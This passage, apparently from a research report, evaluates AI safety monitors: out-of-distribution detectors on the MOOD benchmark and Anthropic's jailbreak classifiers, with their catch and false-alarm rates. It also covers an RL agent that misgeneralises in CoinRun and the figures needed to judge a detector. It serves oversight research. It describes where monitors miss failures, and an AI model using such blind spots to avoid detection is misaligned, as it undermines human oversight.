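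The monitor does worse than random checks on some kinds of failure. The best combination flags 0.7% of missing-tool failures and 0.6% of insecure code, but 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so checking a random 1% of conversations would catch more of both failures. With the Mahalanobis distance alone added to the guard model, the rates are 2.7% and 1.8%, slightly better than random. Random checks can also measure what the monitor misses, which the monitor can't do itself. But this is slow, because with one failure in about 18,000 unflagged conversations, a reviewer would have to read about 18,000 of them to expect to find one.

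Plaut describes an experiment in which OOD detectors did no better than chance. An agent had learned to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right. When his team moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right. The agent could ask an expert to take over, and the team compared ways of deciding when to ask. Two established kinds of OOD detector, an ensemble and a method that draws a boundary around the training data, did not beat asking at random before each level. Asking when the agent's highest action probability was low did better, as did asking with a fixed probability at every step, which in effect calls for help when a level is taking too long.

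This result comes from one game with a subtle change, and Plaut notes that the second method works only because running to the wall does no harm. It still suggests an easy precaution, including random checking as a baseline when testing a detector. A random baseline would have revealed the two weak spots in MOOD immediately.

The money might also go towards a better classifier. When the MOOD guard models are trained on six other kinds of failure, a catch needs to be worth 193 false alarms, compared with 255 for the original guard model with both detectors. But someone has to find and label the extra examples, and they help only if unforeseen failures have something in common with the known ones.

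Even where a strong classifier exists, it may be too expensive to run on everything. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind combined probes on a model's activations with a language model, which they used only when the probe's result was uncertain. The combination used the language model less than 10% of the time and missed less than the language model did alone. The researchers report that their findings informed probes that the company has deployed against cyber misuse. These probes learn from examples of the misuse, so they are an alternative to an OOD detector only for dangers that someone has foreseen.

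### Operating points that people accept

There is no general standard for an acceptable detector, but several fields state their limits. The most specific figures from an AI developer are for Anthropic's classifiers, which aim to block jailbreaks that would get its models to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms. The strictest allowed false alarms to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The other two were 5%, for single questions and for a benchmark of excessive refusals. On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's own service, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

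Cunningham and colleagues write that the earlier system's refusal rate and the computation it required limited its use in practice. Their new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where its alarms had no effect on users. Anthropic's public summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that the new system adds about 1% more computation.

| Use | What an alarm does | Stated operating point |
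|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak classifiers, 2025 | Refuses the user | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Jailbreak classifiers, 2026, complete system | Would refuse the user | 0.05% of traffic flagged |
| Two-stage jailbreak classifiers, 2026, first stage | Starts a second check | About 10% of traffic passed on |
| Misuse monitoring benchmark | Starts an audit | Under 10% false alarms |
| Security alerts, simulated | Goes to an analyst | 61% of attacks caught, 5.8 false alarms a day |
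| Robot tasks, simulated | Stops and resets the robot | Break-even at 2.0% to 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer, hypothetical | Leads to a biopsy | Up to ten biopsies per cancer |

The acceptable alarm rate depends on how much work each alarm creates. The first stage of Anthropic's system passes on a share of traffic about 200 times as large as the share the complete system flags. The misuse benchmark's false-positive limit of 10% would be far too high for a large service where people review the alarms. If one in 10,000 cases were misuse, a monitor at that limit would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every true one, even if it caught every case.

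Security monitoring is the clearest case in which a detector that misses many events is still useful. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the recommended system caught 61% of simulated attacks and raised 5.8 false alarms a day, which would take an analyst about half an hour to check at 12 an hour. A model trained on labelled examples caught 54% with 2.2 false alarms a day. Checking 3.6 more false alarms a day is little extra work for catching another 7% of attacks if an undetected one could shut down a company. However, the attacks were simulated, and real networks may produce more varied harmless traffic.

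These figures do not show that an OOD detector for language models would be acceptable at the same rates. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a monitor would flag about one of MOOD's 2,160 safe conversations, so the benchmark cannot measure what its monitors would catch at that rate. MOOD's 1% false-alarm rate is 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's current system flags. The current evidence therefore applies to detectors that send conversations to a reviewer or a second classifier, and hardly at all to detectors that block users.

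### Figures that a claim of acceptability must state

A detection rate and a false-alarm rate are not enough to show that a detector is good enough to use. The next table lists what else a claim needs, with the corresponding figures for MOOD's best combination on Gemma 2 9B:

| Figure | MOOD's best combination |
|---|---|
| Detection rate for each kind of event | 0.6% to 89.7% for unforeseen failures |
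| False-alarm rate on familiar inputs | 1%, from 2,160 conversations |
| False-alarm rate on harmless, unfamiliar inputs | 97.8% on Swahili; other kinds not tested |
| Base rate in real use | Unknown; one in 10,000 assumed here |
| Alarms, compared with review capacity | About 10,045 per million conversations |
| Response to an alarm and its cost | Depends on the user |
| Required value of a catch | About 219 false alarms, or 255 for unforeseen failures |
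| Best alternative at the same cost | Guard model trained on more kinds of failure |

The uncertainty in the false-alarm rate alone, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 1.4%, means the required value of 219 could be anywhere from about 130 to 310. The base rate is usually much less certain than the false-alarm rate. Someone who does not know the base rate can instead calculate how common the event must be for the detector to be worth running. For example, if catching one failure is worth 1,000 false alarms, this combination breaks even at about one failure in 46,000 conversations.
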